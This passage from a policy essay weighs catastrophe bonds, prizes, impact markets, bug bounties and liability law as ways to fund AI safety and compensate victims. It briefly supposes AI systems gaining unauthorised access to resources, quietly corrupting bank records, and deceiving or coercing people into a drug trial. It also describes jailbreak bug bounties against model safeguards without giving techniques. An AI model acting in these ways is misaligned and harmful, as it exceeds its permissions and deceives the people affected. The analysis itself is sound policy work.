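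Investors could buy a safe asset instead, so the bond must yield enough to compensate them for the risk. If the trigger is too easy to reach, no yield is high enough and nobody buys the bond.

In the model, the yield falls when the system's expected impact improves, because a payout becomes less likely. It also falls when investors become less uncertain about the impact, as long as the trigger lies below the impact they expect. For example, if the trigger is four units of *s* below the expected impact, the chance of a payout is 1.8%. If the developer discloses enough to reduce *s* by a fifth, the same distance is five units and the chance falls to 0.67%. A developer could therefore lower its yield by making its system safer or easier to understand.

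But a developer could also lower its bond's yield by writing a trigger that hardly ever fires. Investors lose money when the trigger fires, so they should accept a lower yield on a bond that pays victims only in very unusual cases. This follows from the designers' own model, although they expect investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is too narrow. Investors may well demand more for vague wording, which is hard to price, but a precise trigger that excludes most harm would suit both them and the developer. Victims have no part in the sale, so a regulator would have to set a minimum for what the trigger covers.

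### What a lower coupon is worth

Under either proposal, the developer's incentive to do safety work depends on how much that work lowers what it pays investors. The model of AI risk bonds can't show how strong this incentive is, because it takes the expected impact and the uncertainty as given when pricing the bond. It leaves out the developer's choice of effort and the cost of improving either input.

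In Reti and Weil's example, a developer that pays $10 million a year at a coupon of 10% has $100 million of cover. If better safety work cut the coupon by two percentage points, the developer would save $2 million a year, or 1% of a $200 million safety budget. The table shows how the saving grows with the amount of cover.

| Cover per developer | Yearly coupon at 12% | Yearly saving from a two-point cut |
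|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| $1 billion | $120 million | $20 million |
| $2.5 billion | $300 million | $50 million |

The safety work in the earlier catastrophe example cost $50 million a year. A two-point cut pays for that work only if the developer has $2.5 billion of cover, five times what Reti and Weil initially expect for the whole industry. Few developers would voluntarily pay $300 million a year for that much cover, so a regulator would have to require it.

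The cut might be larger than two points. Under Reti and Weil's formula with a multiple of 5, halving the expected loss from 2% to 1% would halve the coupon from 12% to 6%, saving $6 million a year on $100 million of cover. But actual coupons may fall less. Beazley's latest issue had an average expected loss of 1.39% and an average coupon of 8.83%, according to Artemis. The class with an expected loss of 2.05% therefore paid 1.67 points more than average for 0.66 points of extra expected loss, or about 2.5 points of coupon per point of expected loss. At that rate, halving the expected loss would save the developer only $2.5 million a year.

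A coupon has an advantage over a long-deferred bonus, because the developer saves money every year without first having to build up a clean record. But investors must tell careful developers from careless ones, and they would rely on auditors whom the developers pay. The AI risk bond proposal compares this to the conflict of interest at credit rating agencies. It suggests that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, that auditors do no consulting for the same developer, and that an oversight board review a random sample of reports.

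These rules would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor but wouldn't help the auditor judge how dangerous a system is. The designers accept that auditors can't predict unpredictable behaviour and would instead have them certify how rigorous the developer's risk management is. A developer with good procedures and half-hearted testing might still earn a low coupon.

### When somebody else pays for the harm

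A catastrophe bond can also weaken an incentive the developer already had. Suppose a developer could cause $100 million of harm and would have to pay for it. Without a bond, a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of this by one percentage point is worth $1 million a year to the developer. With $100 million of cover, investors pay for the harm, and the precaution is worth only what it saves on the coupon. The bond weakens incentives less when the harm far exceeds the developer's assets. A developer with $4 billion that causes $10 billion of harm loses everything whether or not investors contribute $100 million.

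There is some evidence of this effect among insurance companies that sponsor catastrophe bonds. Götze and Gürtler's *Risk transfer and moral hazard* (2020) studied US insurers whose bonds pay according to the sponsor's own losses, an arrangement called an indemnity trigger. Using insurers' spending on claims handling as an indirect measure of care, they found signs of moral hazard before a disaster but not after one. Their earlier summary of the work, published under the same title in 2018, reports that the effect was stronger in bonds with higher expected losses. Sponsors that kept a share of the loss had better incentives to contain it, so a regulator might require AI developers to keep a share too.

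The usual remedy for moral hazard is to base the payout on a physical measurement that the sponsor can't influence, such as, in Jamaica's case, the air pressure inside a hurricane. A measurable trigger doesn't remove an AI developer's moral hazard in the same way, because the developer can affect whether its system gains unauthorised access to resources.

### What happened to the pandemic bonds

In 2017, the World Bank tried to insure against a disaster that is harder to measure. It issued $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts with insurers. Payouts would go to the world's poorest countries, and donors paid the premiums. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the conditions for a coronavirus payout included at least 250 deaths in developing countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, exponential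 growth in cases, and a wait of at least 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak.

The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. The Center for Global Development explains that the terms required 20 deaths in a neighbouring country, and only a few deaths were recorded in Uganda, though more may have gone unrecorded. A separate cash fund, which a committee could release at its discretion, paid $61.4 million for this outbreak and an earlier one.

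The bonds paid out slowly for Covid-19. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March 2020, but the calculation also needed data from the following week, and the report confirming it was dated 16 April. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020) says countries had to wait until mid-May for payouts, while investors had already received almost $100 million in interest by the end of February. The payout was $195.84 million, less than half of the total cover, because only a sixth of the money in the larger class of bonds covered coronaviruses.

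The bonds were not a financial failure for the donors, who had paid $107.2 million in premiums. Supporters can also point out that the eligible countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met. But the cases came from 59 countries, as Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing*, so there were earlier signs of a widespread crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, privately called the scheme "a dumb idea", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The World Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020.

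Meenan blames the growth condition for much of the delay and complexity. It was one of seven criteria, and the bonds might easily have paid nothing if reported cases had followed a slightly different path. Each extra condition makes the cover cheaper by reducing the chance of a payout, but it also adds a way for a real disaster to fail to trigger one. Meenan recommends starting with simple triggers and adding complexity later.

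### Why an AI trigger would be harder

An AI trigger would probably resemble the pandemic bonds' trigger more than Jamaica's. Weather agencies can measure a hurricane without the sponsor's help. Death counts depend on which countries test and keep records, and many measures of an AI incident would depend on the developer's own logs.

According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), AI catastrophe bonds don't yet exist because there is no accepted measurable trigger. The paper points out that possible triggers, such as a service outage, the withdrawal of a model or a published account of a failure, may not match the losses people suffer, a problem called basis risk. For example, a six-hour outage might cost almost nothing on a Sunday, while a model that quietly corrupted bank records might never go offline.

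Readers raised similar problems in the comments on Reti and Weil's AI Frontiers article. One called the triggers "a little hand wavy" and asked whether an AI system controls money held in the name of a person who does what it tells them. The same reader asked what would happen if AI systems from several developers caused the harm together, or if a person used AI to obtain a biological weapon. Using court decisions as triggers doesn't avoid these questions, because the contract still has to specify which kinds of judgment count.

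Freezing the collateral until a court rules on the cause would stop it from going back to investors in the meantime, but victims would still have to wait for the ruling. A government could pay them immediately and take reimbursement from the collateral if the court ruled that the trigger had been met. The Center for Global Development suggested that the World Bank could similarly advance money when a pandemic payout looked inevitable.

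Reti and Weil expect the best triggers to emerge through the market. They acknowledge that actual incidents would be the most convincing test, but severe incidents are rare, and developers may change their systems several times between one and the next. A regulator could instead run practice claims, asking the calculation agent and a panel of judges to apply the contract to past near misses. Large disagreements would show that the wording needed more work before anyone sold the bond.

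### Would investors provide enough money?

Investors like natural catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably also make AI companies' shares fall, so investors would lose their bond principal just when the rest of their portfolio was losing value. Many already have a lot to lose from such a fall. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT.

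Reti and Weil reply that investors could hold the bonds while betting against technology shares. This would work if the bets rose in value after a catastrophe, but the bets would lose money in every year that technology shares went up. Investors would want a higher coupon to make up for those losses, so developers would get less cover for their money.

The price might still be useful as a public estimate of AI risk. Reti and Weil think that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk would seem to be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they didn't understand the contract or didn't want more exposure to AI shares. Even if the bonds sold, the price would be hard to interpret, because a coupon of 12% implies an expected loss of about 4% at the average multiple for property bonds, but only 1.1% at a multiple of 11. *Underwriting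 the Agent Economy* concludes that the bonds can't replace standards, audits and insurers' own checks, because someone still has to assess the developer before the sale.

The collateral would also be small compared with the harm. Reti and Weil's $500 million would cover 5% of a $10 billion catastrophe and 0.5% of a $100 billion one. They describe this as a starting point, but a $5 billion AI market would be about four times as large as the market for publicly documented cyber catastrophe bonds, which Artemis put at $1.235 billion at the end of 2025. Cyber bonds provide only about 0.5% of all cyber cover, partly because, unlike ordinary insurance, they need a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover.

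Because the bonds are fully collateralized, victims can collect even after the developer and its insurers have failed. The bonds could therefore be a useful layer of compensation alongside insurance, an industry mutual or a government guarantee. They could not cover the largest catastrophes because, as one reader of Reti and Weil's article objected, the worst ones would leave no courts to rule on whether the trigger had been met and nobody to measure the damage.

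## Can prizes reward safety work after its value is known?

A prize pays for a specific achievement, such as a testing method that developers adopt or a flaw that somebody finds and fixes. It can therefore cost the sponsor far less than a no-accident bonus, which a careless developer would usually collect too. In Noe and Young's example of the scientist, the bonus contains no rent (pay beyond what is needed to compensate for the effort) because only hard work can produce the invention.

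The team again earns some rent if it could also get the result by luck. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of inventing a better way to detect hidden flaws in AI models if it spends $1 million, and a 2% chance of finding one by luck if it doesn't. The prize has to be $12.5 million to justify the work. The sponsor then pays $1.25 million on average, of which $250,000 is rent.

Prizes can also make it worthwhile to share safety techniques. If a technique costs a developer $20 million to produce, saves it $15 million and is worth $100 million to its rivals, the developer won't produce it unless someone else contributes at least $5 million.

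Inventing a method doesn't ensure that anyone uses it properly. A developer could win a prize for a monitoring tool and then ignore its warnings. Prizes can therefore increase the supply of safety methods, but they do little about moral hazard in everyday safety work.

### Targets, purchases and later judgments

An ordinary prize sets a target, so researchers know what they have to achieve. But the sponsor must know what to ask for, and a team may meet the target with something nobody wants.

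In an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidise purchases of a product that meets a specification. The supplier earns the subsidy only when buyers order the product, so passing a laboratory test isn't enough. Retroactive funders set no target, so researchers decide what to work on.

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a major cause of pneumonia. According to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2016), six donors committed $1.5 billion to speed up the vaccines' development, supply and use in developing countries. Manufacturers received $7 for each early dose, including $3.50 from the donors' fund, which could subsidise about 430 million doses at that rate. In return, they agreed to supply later doses for no more than $3.50. A manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how many doses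 it promised to supply each year, which gave it a reason to build factories.

More than 50 developing countries introduced the vaccine in the first years after 2010. Gavi's *Positive impact of Advance Market Commitment highlighted in report* (2016) reports that children in the poorest countries received it faster than ever, "thanks in part" to the commitment. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, ran the scheme, so it had a reason to stress the good news when summarising Boston Consulting Group's independent evaluation, but the claim is modest. In 2020, the economist Michael Kremer, who had helped develop the idea, and two colleagues put the number of children immunised at more than 150 million and the lives saved at about 700,000. Both figures include children who would have received the vaccines without the commitment.

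The scheme is weaker evidence that such commitments lead to inventions. Children in the United States had received an earlier pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, and Pfizer and GSK were already developing newer ones when donors launched the scheme in 2007. These two companies received most of the money, and the third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified only at the end of 2019. In its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called for a critical review of the model because the COVAX scheme for Covid-19 vaccines was copying it.

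An AI regulator could use the same approach for a safety tool that already works in the laboratory, for example by paying part of the price each time a company installs it. Writing a specification for a method of making advanced AI systems reliably safe would be much harder.

### How early investors fit in

Researchers need money before they can win a retroactive reward, and impact certificates are one way to raise it. *Impact Markets*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares them to venture capital for charity. A project's founder sells shares in it to investors, who hope a charitable funder will later pay for the results.

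Manifund, a website that hosts such projects, gives the example of a research team that needs $5,000 for a model to help prevent pandemics. An investor buys $3,000 of certificates at a valuation of $6,000, which gives him half of the project. If a foundation later values the work at $20,000 and buys all the certificates, the investor receives $10,000. If nobody buys them, he loses his $3,000.

This arrangement moves the job of predicting success from the foundation to the investors. A foundation that expects one project in ten to succeed can wait and assess only the successes. But it still has to pay for the other nine, because investors will lose money on average unless each success earns at least ten times what a project costs.

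### Optimism's funding rounds

Optimism, the Ethereum network whose small first round was described earlier, has run the largest experiment with retroactive funding, although it didn't use impact certificates. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total funding for the first four rounds at more than $100 million. Optimism pays in its own digital token, OP, so the dollar value depends on the token's price.

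The organisers kept changing how voters judged projects. The table takes its formulas from Briman and colleagues and its account of the problems from *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* (Cervone, 2024). Cervone's company, Open Source Observer, analysed the rounds for Optimism.

| Round | What voters judged | How votes became awards | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
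| 2 | About 200 nominated projects | Average of the votes | Voters had little guidance and improvised their own methods |
| 3 | More than 600 projects | Median vote, with a minimum of 17 votes | The number of projects overwhelmed voters, and borderline projects campaigned for votes |
| 4 | Measures of activity, which a formula applied to more than 200 projects | Median vote, with a cap on awards | The measures missed quality and momentum |
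| 5 | 20 to 30 projects each, in a single category | Mostly similar votes for large and small projects | The best projects received too little, and teams could gain by splitting up |

Voters could also gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine voters think a project deserves 10% of the money and a tenth thinks it deserves 30%. If all ten vote honestly, the average is 12%. If the tenth votes to give the project all the money, the average rises to 19%, which is closer to what that voter wanted. A median is harder for one voter to move, but Briman and colleagues show that all four formulas used in the first four rounds can reward dishonest votes. They recommend a rule that adds artificial votes to the real ones so that the medians fit the budget and nobody gains by exaggerating. They tested the rule on simulated voters, and even if it works with real ones, it won't help them judge which projects were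 useful.

In Round 5, 79 of about 130 applicants shared 8 million OP, according to Cervone. Many voters wanted to give every project something and were wary of giving any a lot. Cervone recalls that a small project might receive 1% to 2% of the money and a large one 3% to 5%. A large project that entered as five small ones could therefore have received 5% to 10%. Voters with relevant expertise chose quite differently from the others, and about 80% of survey respondents preferred the experts' choices after seeing both.

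For the next season, *Retro Funding S7*, a proposal Cervone posted under the name cerv1.eth, asked voters to choose between scoring formulas instead of projects. This saves them from comparing hundreds of projects, but applicants can see from a published formula which numbers to increase. An AI safety fund that scored tools by downloads would have the same problem, and it would miss a method that only five developers used, even if all five needed it.

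Cervone concluded in 2024 that no data yet showed that retroactive funding produced better outcomes. Optimism has since gathered more figures on the projects it pays, but without a control group it can't tell how much of the work would have happened anyway. In interviews, people from established projects generally said that the money didn't change their plans, while younger projects used it to hire people and cover running costs. A fund could learn more by choosing at random which borderline projects to reward, then following both those it rewarded and those it didn't.

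### Trials of impact certificates

Impact certificates have had much smaller trials. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* describes one in which Scott Alexander promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects, and investors funded 18 of them. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at prices based mainly on the median valuation. Investors lost money on 17 projects and got back 25 times their investment on the other.

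That pattern is common in venture capital, and 18 projects are too few to show whether investors can pick successful projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, Manifund thought the round had gone fine but was not a great success, perhaps a 6 out of 10. Manifund planned to assess projects more often and to let people who weren't accredited investors trade with charity dollars.

*Manifund Q1 Retro* reports that in the next, larger round, Alexander first gave $1.35 million in ordinary grants to 33 projects, then offered the other applicants a place in the impact market. The two methods are hard to compare because the market received the projects he had already passed over.

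*When you donate can matter more than where* estimates what an AI safety certificate might have earned if a market for such certificates had existed. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, raised $599,700 in 2023. The post gives it credit for 20% of a $160 million grant in 2026, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised in 2023. A $143,000 stake from 2023 would then be worth $7.6 million. But the calculation measures success by how much later donors gave, which can be a poor guide to how much the work improved safety.

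### AI safety prizes and bug bounties

Recent AI safety prizes have attracted many entries for fairly small sums. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes SafeBench, a competition for tests that measure AI risks. Nearly 100 teams entered. Three won $50,000 each and five won $20,000 each, for a total of $250,000. The Center for AI Safety says that the US and British government AI institutes and Anthropic had already used one of the winners, Cybench, to test frontier models. A retroactive prize should reward this sort of adoption, but it also suggests that Cybench might have been just as useful without the prize.

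A 2025 contest to find safety flaws in gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI had published, offered $500,000 in prizes and drew more than 600 submissions (ndurner, *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*). That averages at most about $830 per submission, for what may have been weeks of work. Many entrants presumably also wanted the recognition or enjoyed the problem. A sponsor can get a lot of work cheaply this way, but the prizes don't pay researchers enough to live on.

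Bug bounties pay people who find flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI use them to look for "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that get a model to answer a whole set of questions its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype safeguard, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams won a total of $55,000, including one team that found a universal jailbreak.

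The two versions differed, so the second result doesn't prove that the first group missed something. But it does show why an uncollected bounty is limited evidence of safety. A collected bounty is more informative because it identifies a flaw that the developer can repair. Anthropic now runs a continuing programme, partly to test whether its own monitoring detects the attacks (*Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*).

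OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made a similar programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI did not say how many rewards it had paid. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate public programme that covers the hijacking of AI agents, among other problems. A hijacking has to work at least half the time to qualify, and the programme excludes jailbreaks.

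Bounties reward people for revealing problems that a developer would have reason to hide if it were charged for near misses. But the developer still decides which flaws qualify, how much to pay and whether to fix them. Someone who finds a serious flaw could also sell it to an attacker for more than $50,000. A regulator could fund larger bounties itself and withhold part of each reward until an independent tester confirms the repair.

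### Paying for luck

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that retroactive funding encourages people to take risks with other people's welfare. Investors profit if a project turns out well, but they lose no more if it turns out terribly than if it achieves nothing, because the certificates are worth zero in both cases.

Take a project with a 90% chance of a $10 million benefit and a 10% chance of a $200 million harm. Its expected value is

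0.9 × $10 million − 0.1 × $200 million = −$11 million.

A funder that pays the full value of good results would pay $10 million nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, so the expected prize is $9 million. If the project costs $1 million, investors expect a profit of $8 million, even if everyone agrees that the project shouldn't go ahead. Other people bear most of the losses, as with limited liability.

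Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry especially about work on extreme risks, where a project might publicise dangerous information or intensify competition between AI developers. One winning SafeBench test is a mild example. It measures whether models can find mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, and the organisers acknowledge that such abilities can be used for both good and harm. Judges can refuse to pay for a risky project, but the team may already have published it.

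The organisers of one impact market replied that prize contests and ordinary financial markets already create this mismatch, and that anyone with money can reward whatever they like. They compared abandoning the idea for this reason to giving up on self-driving cars because someone might tamper with street signs. But an organised market would make such rewards more common, and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt point out that the people who set one up may also hope to be paid if it succeeds.

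### Proposed remedies and their costs

The main remedy is to cap the reward at the project's expected value when it began. The project in the example would then earn nothing even if it went well. Denis Drescher, who worked on the impact market, developed a version called "attributed impact". In a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker*, he presented it as one of five remedies to use together and was not confident that even all five would be enough.

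Judges would have to reconstruct what people knew at the start, after learning that the project went well. Suppose hindsight leads them to put the original chance of disaster at 2% instead of 10%. They would calculate an expected value of

0.98 × $10 million − 0.02 × $200 million = $5.8 million,

and pay for the project after all. Any estimate below about 4.8% makes the project look worthwhile. The remedy also gives up much of the appeal of retroactive funding, which was that judges could look at results and leave the forecasting to others.

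One careless funder can also undo the caution of the rest. If investors see a 20% chance that somebody will ignore the rule and pay the full $10 million for a success, the expected prize is still $1.8 million, enough to finance a $1 million project. Short selling the certificates doesn't solve this, because their expected price reflects the chance of a payout. Someone who sold them short below that price because the project was harmful would lose money on average.

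Some commenters on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post suggested that teams post collateral and lose it if their project does harm. In the example, the collateral would have to be at least $80 million, because a 10% chance of losing it must outweigh an expected profit of $8 million. Few research teams could raise that much. Requiring large collateral would also discourage worthwhile but risky projects, and traders might move to a market without the requirement.

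Others preferred compulsory insurance. A fair premium against the $200 million harm would be $20 million, more than the expected prize, so the project wouldn't go ahead. Insurers would forecast the harm, and judges would assess it only after it happened. But the team would have to buy the policy at the start, before it knew whether it would sell a certificate, and the insurer would need enough capital to pay. Insurance, like the other remedy, also wouldn't work if a disaster left nobody to collect.

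A funder could instead exclude dangerous kinds of work and require approval before a project starts. This seems the most practical remedy for AI safety, where a short list of eligible work could include repairing known flaws and repeating published tests. However, reviewers may reject unusual ideas, and a project can become more dangerous after they approve it.

### Will the payer still be there?

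Once the work is finished, the funder already has the benefit, so it gains nothing more from that project by paying. A funder that wants to run more rounds has a reason to pay, because it needs to protect its reputation, but its priorities or finances may change before it does.

Optimism set aside 859 million OP for retroactive funding. By August 2026, it had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of that. Optimism paused the programme after paying the last Season 7 awards and expects to release no OP for it in the year to April 2027, according to its *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026). It says it is keeping the rest for future rewards, which should support its strategic priorities. No contract seems to have required Optimism to continue, but anyone who had worked in the hope of a 2026 round had no one to pay them for it.

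Charitable funders can disappear. The FTX Future Fund approved a $500,000 grant to develop impact markets around April 2022, according to *What happened to impact markets?*, a retrospective by a co-founder of Manifund. The FTX cryptocurrency exchange, whose founders financed the fund, went bankrupt that November. The vaccine commitment was more credible because donors signed binding agreements and the World Bank backed the payments. Gavi says supply contracts run until 2029, nine years after the pilot ended.

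A prize has to be larger if investors doubt that the funder will pay. Suppose a project costs $1 million, has a 50% chance of success and would receive its prize after three years. Investors who want a 10% yearly return need a prize of about $2.7 million if they are sure the funder will pay, but $4.4 million if they think there is only a 60% chance of payment. A funder that always intended to pay would therefore spend an average of $2.2 million instead of $1.3 million. Putting the money in escrow, as with the subsidies described earlier, would remove most of that extra cost, provided the funder also named the judges and set a date for their decision.

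A prize that arrives years later can't pay salaries or computing bills during the work, even if the team is sure to win it. A large AI developer can wait three years for the money, but a university group or a new non-profit usually can't, and a wealthy investor may know too little about the field to fund the team. Relying on prizes alone would therefore favour people who already have money. A funder could give a small team a $1 million grant to cover the whole cost of the work, and add a smaller prize if other groups later adopted the result. Somebody would still have to judge the team before awarding the grant.

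## Do bonds and rewards replace liability law or complete it?

Even without a bond or reward scheme, liability law puts some of an AI developer's money at stake, because the developer may have to pay damages if its system injures someone. Whether a bond or a reward adds to that stake depends mainly on who receives the money and how much the developer has left after the accident.

| | Liability | Performance bond | Reward for a clean record |
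|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The victim proves harm, causation and usually carelessness or a defect | The regulator shows that the trigger occurred | The developer shows that it met the condition |
| When money moves | Often years after the harm | Before the work starts, and again when the bond is forfeited or expires | At the end of the clean period |
| Who receives it | Victims | Victims or the treasury, depending on the terms | The developer |
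| If the developer is bankrupt | Victims share what is left with other creditors | The custodian or surety still pays, up to the amount of the bond | The payer keeps the reward, and victims get nothing from it |

Negligence is especially hard to prove with AI because the developer holds most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't show negligence when the decisions about design, training and safety were made inside a laboratory they can't enter. A bond that the developer forfeits whenever a stated event occurs removes the need to prove negligence, as does strict liability, but both also make careful developers pay when they are unlucky.

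### One accident under different rules

Suppose a developer's model could cause an accident that does $2 billion of harm. Safety work costing $15 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. This would prevent $20 million of harm a year on average, so the work is worth doing. The table leaves out any loss of customers or reputation, and the developer has $2 billion except where noted.

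| Rule | What the developer loses after an accident | What the safety work saves it each year | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, and the developer keeps its $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Liability, but the developer has already paid $1.5 billion to shareholders | $500 million | $5 million | $500 million |
| Liability, with a $2 billion cash bond that pays victims | $2 billion | $20 million | $2 billion |
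| Liability plus a $2 billion bond forfeited to the treasury, for a developer with $4 billion | $4 billion | $40 million | $2 billion |
| The same two penalties, for a developer with $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 million | Nothing |
| Liability plus a $25 million reward for each clean year | $2.025 billion | $20.25 million | $2 billion |
| Immunity in return for published safety reports | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

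A bond that pays victims secures a liability the developer already has. It stops the developer from spending or distributing the money before a court rules, but it doesn't change what the developer owes. If the developer would have kept the $2 billion anyway, the bond only adds the cost of tying it up.

A bond forfeited to the treasury is a second penalty on top of damages. A developer with $4 billion would then pay up to $40 million a year for a precaution that prevents only $20 million of harm. The extra penalty could still make sense if victims often failed to prove their cases. If only half of all accidents led to damages, liability would cost the developer an average of $1 billion per accident, and forfeiting a $1 billion bond after every accident would bring that back to the full $2 billion. But when victims did win damages, a developer with only $2 billion would lose the same amount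 as under liability alone, and the treasury would take money that victims needed. Forfeited bonds should therefore go to victims first.

The reward slightly strengthens the developer's reason to be careful, but it weakens liability in another way. Suppose a project earns $30 million a year before safety work and damages. The safety work costs $15 million a year and still leaves $20 million of expected harm, so a developer that had to pay for the harm would drop the project. A reward of $25 million for each clean year is worth $24.75 million to a careful developer, which turns a loss of $5 million into a profit of $19.75 million. The project now goes ahead even though it costs society more than it earns. A regulator can limit this by charging an entrance fee, as Becker and Stigler proposed for officials.

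Immunity from liability is a reward that can remove the incentive to take precautions. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (April 2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for severe harm if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer that had published the reports could negligently skip the $15 million of work and owe nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to such safe harbours because developers that complied with light reporting rules would lose most of their reason to take any precaution the rules don't list. Weil and Arnold would let developers cite their compliance in court as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence.

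### The law at the end of 2026

US politicians increasingly favour liability but disagree about whether existing law is enough. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think current liability law would work better than new rules. But courts have few precedents on how careful an AI developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who gave the system its instructions.

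One early case concerned a teenager's suicide after he used a chatbot made by Character Technologies. The company argued that product liability didn't apply because a chatbot is a service. As Loughran and Jones explain in *Artificial intelligence on trial*, the court rejected this argument at an early stage because the claims concerned design features, such as the lack of age verification. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on whether the design was defective.

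California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier developers, but none appears to require financial security. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds four common duties: developers must write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Most of the frameworks it compares also cover security, whistleblowers and incident reports, and Illinois requires outside evaluation. A developer could apparently comply with all three laws and still be unable to pay for the harm from one serious accident.

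The main federal bills of 2026 also seem to leave this gap. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill relies on testing, published plans, outside evaluators and incident reports (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Neither these sources nor the main descriptions of the FRONTIER Act mention compulsory insurance or bonds.

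The version of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July would require the government to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. The auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer had ignored it. This resembles the clawback on regulators that Bova and colleagues proposed, except that the auditor would lose future business instead of a past payment.

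The bill may still change a great deal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may proceed without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and a business leaders' group has since called for federal rules on AI liability.

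The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defect can therefore claim compensation without proving negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case too hard to prove, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

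The directive also stops member states from capping a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. They could previously set a cap of €70 million or more. However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional property and data. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital would need another legal basis for its claim. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

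The directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance. If a liable company is insolvent, member states may, but don't have to, set up a scheme to compensate the victims, preferably without using public money. An industry fund for AI accidents would fit that description.

### Who pays when the developer can't

If a developer with $4 billion causes $10 billion of harm, ordinary liability leaves victims at least $6 billion short. Four proposals for AI deal with this shortfall very differently.

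Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make developers pay earlier, while they still can. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) after smaller accidents that reveal a risk too large to insure. Weil's example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Their injuries might be modest, but the same behaviour by a more capable system could be catastrophic.

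Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% yearly chance and would do $100 billion of harm. The developer with $4 billion couldn't pay the other $96 billion, so it imposes an average of $960 million a year on other people. If smaller accidents with the same cause happened in half of all years, a court could add a charge of $1.92 billion to the damages for each one. Safety work that halved both risks would then save the developer an average of $480 million a year in these charges, the same amount by which it would reduce the harm the developer can't pay for.

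These damages would be only as accurate as the court's estimate of the catastrophic risk. Weil and Arnold dismiss a tax on AI risk as impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but a court would have to estimate much the same risk to set the damages. The court would at least have evidence from an actual accident, unlike the experts who set Trout's fee. Weil would adjust the damages according to how far the measures that prevent small accidents also prevent catastrophes.

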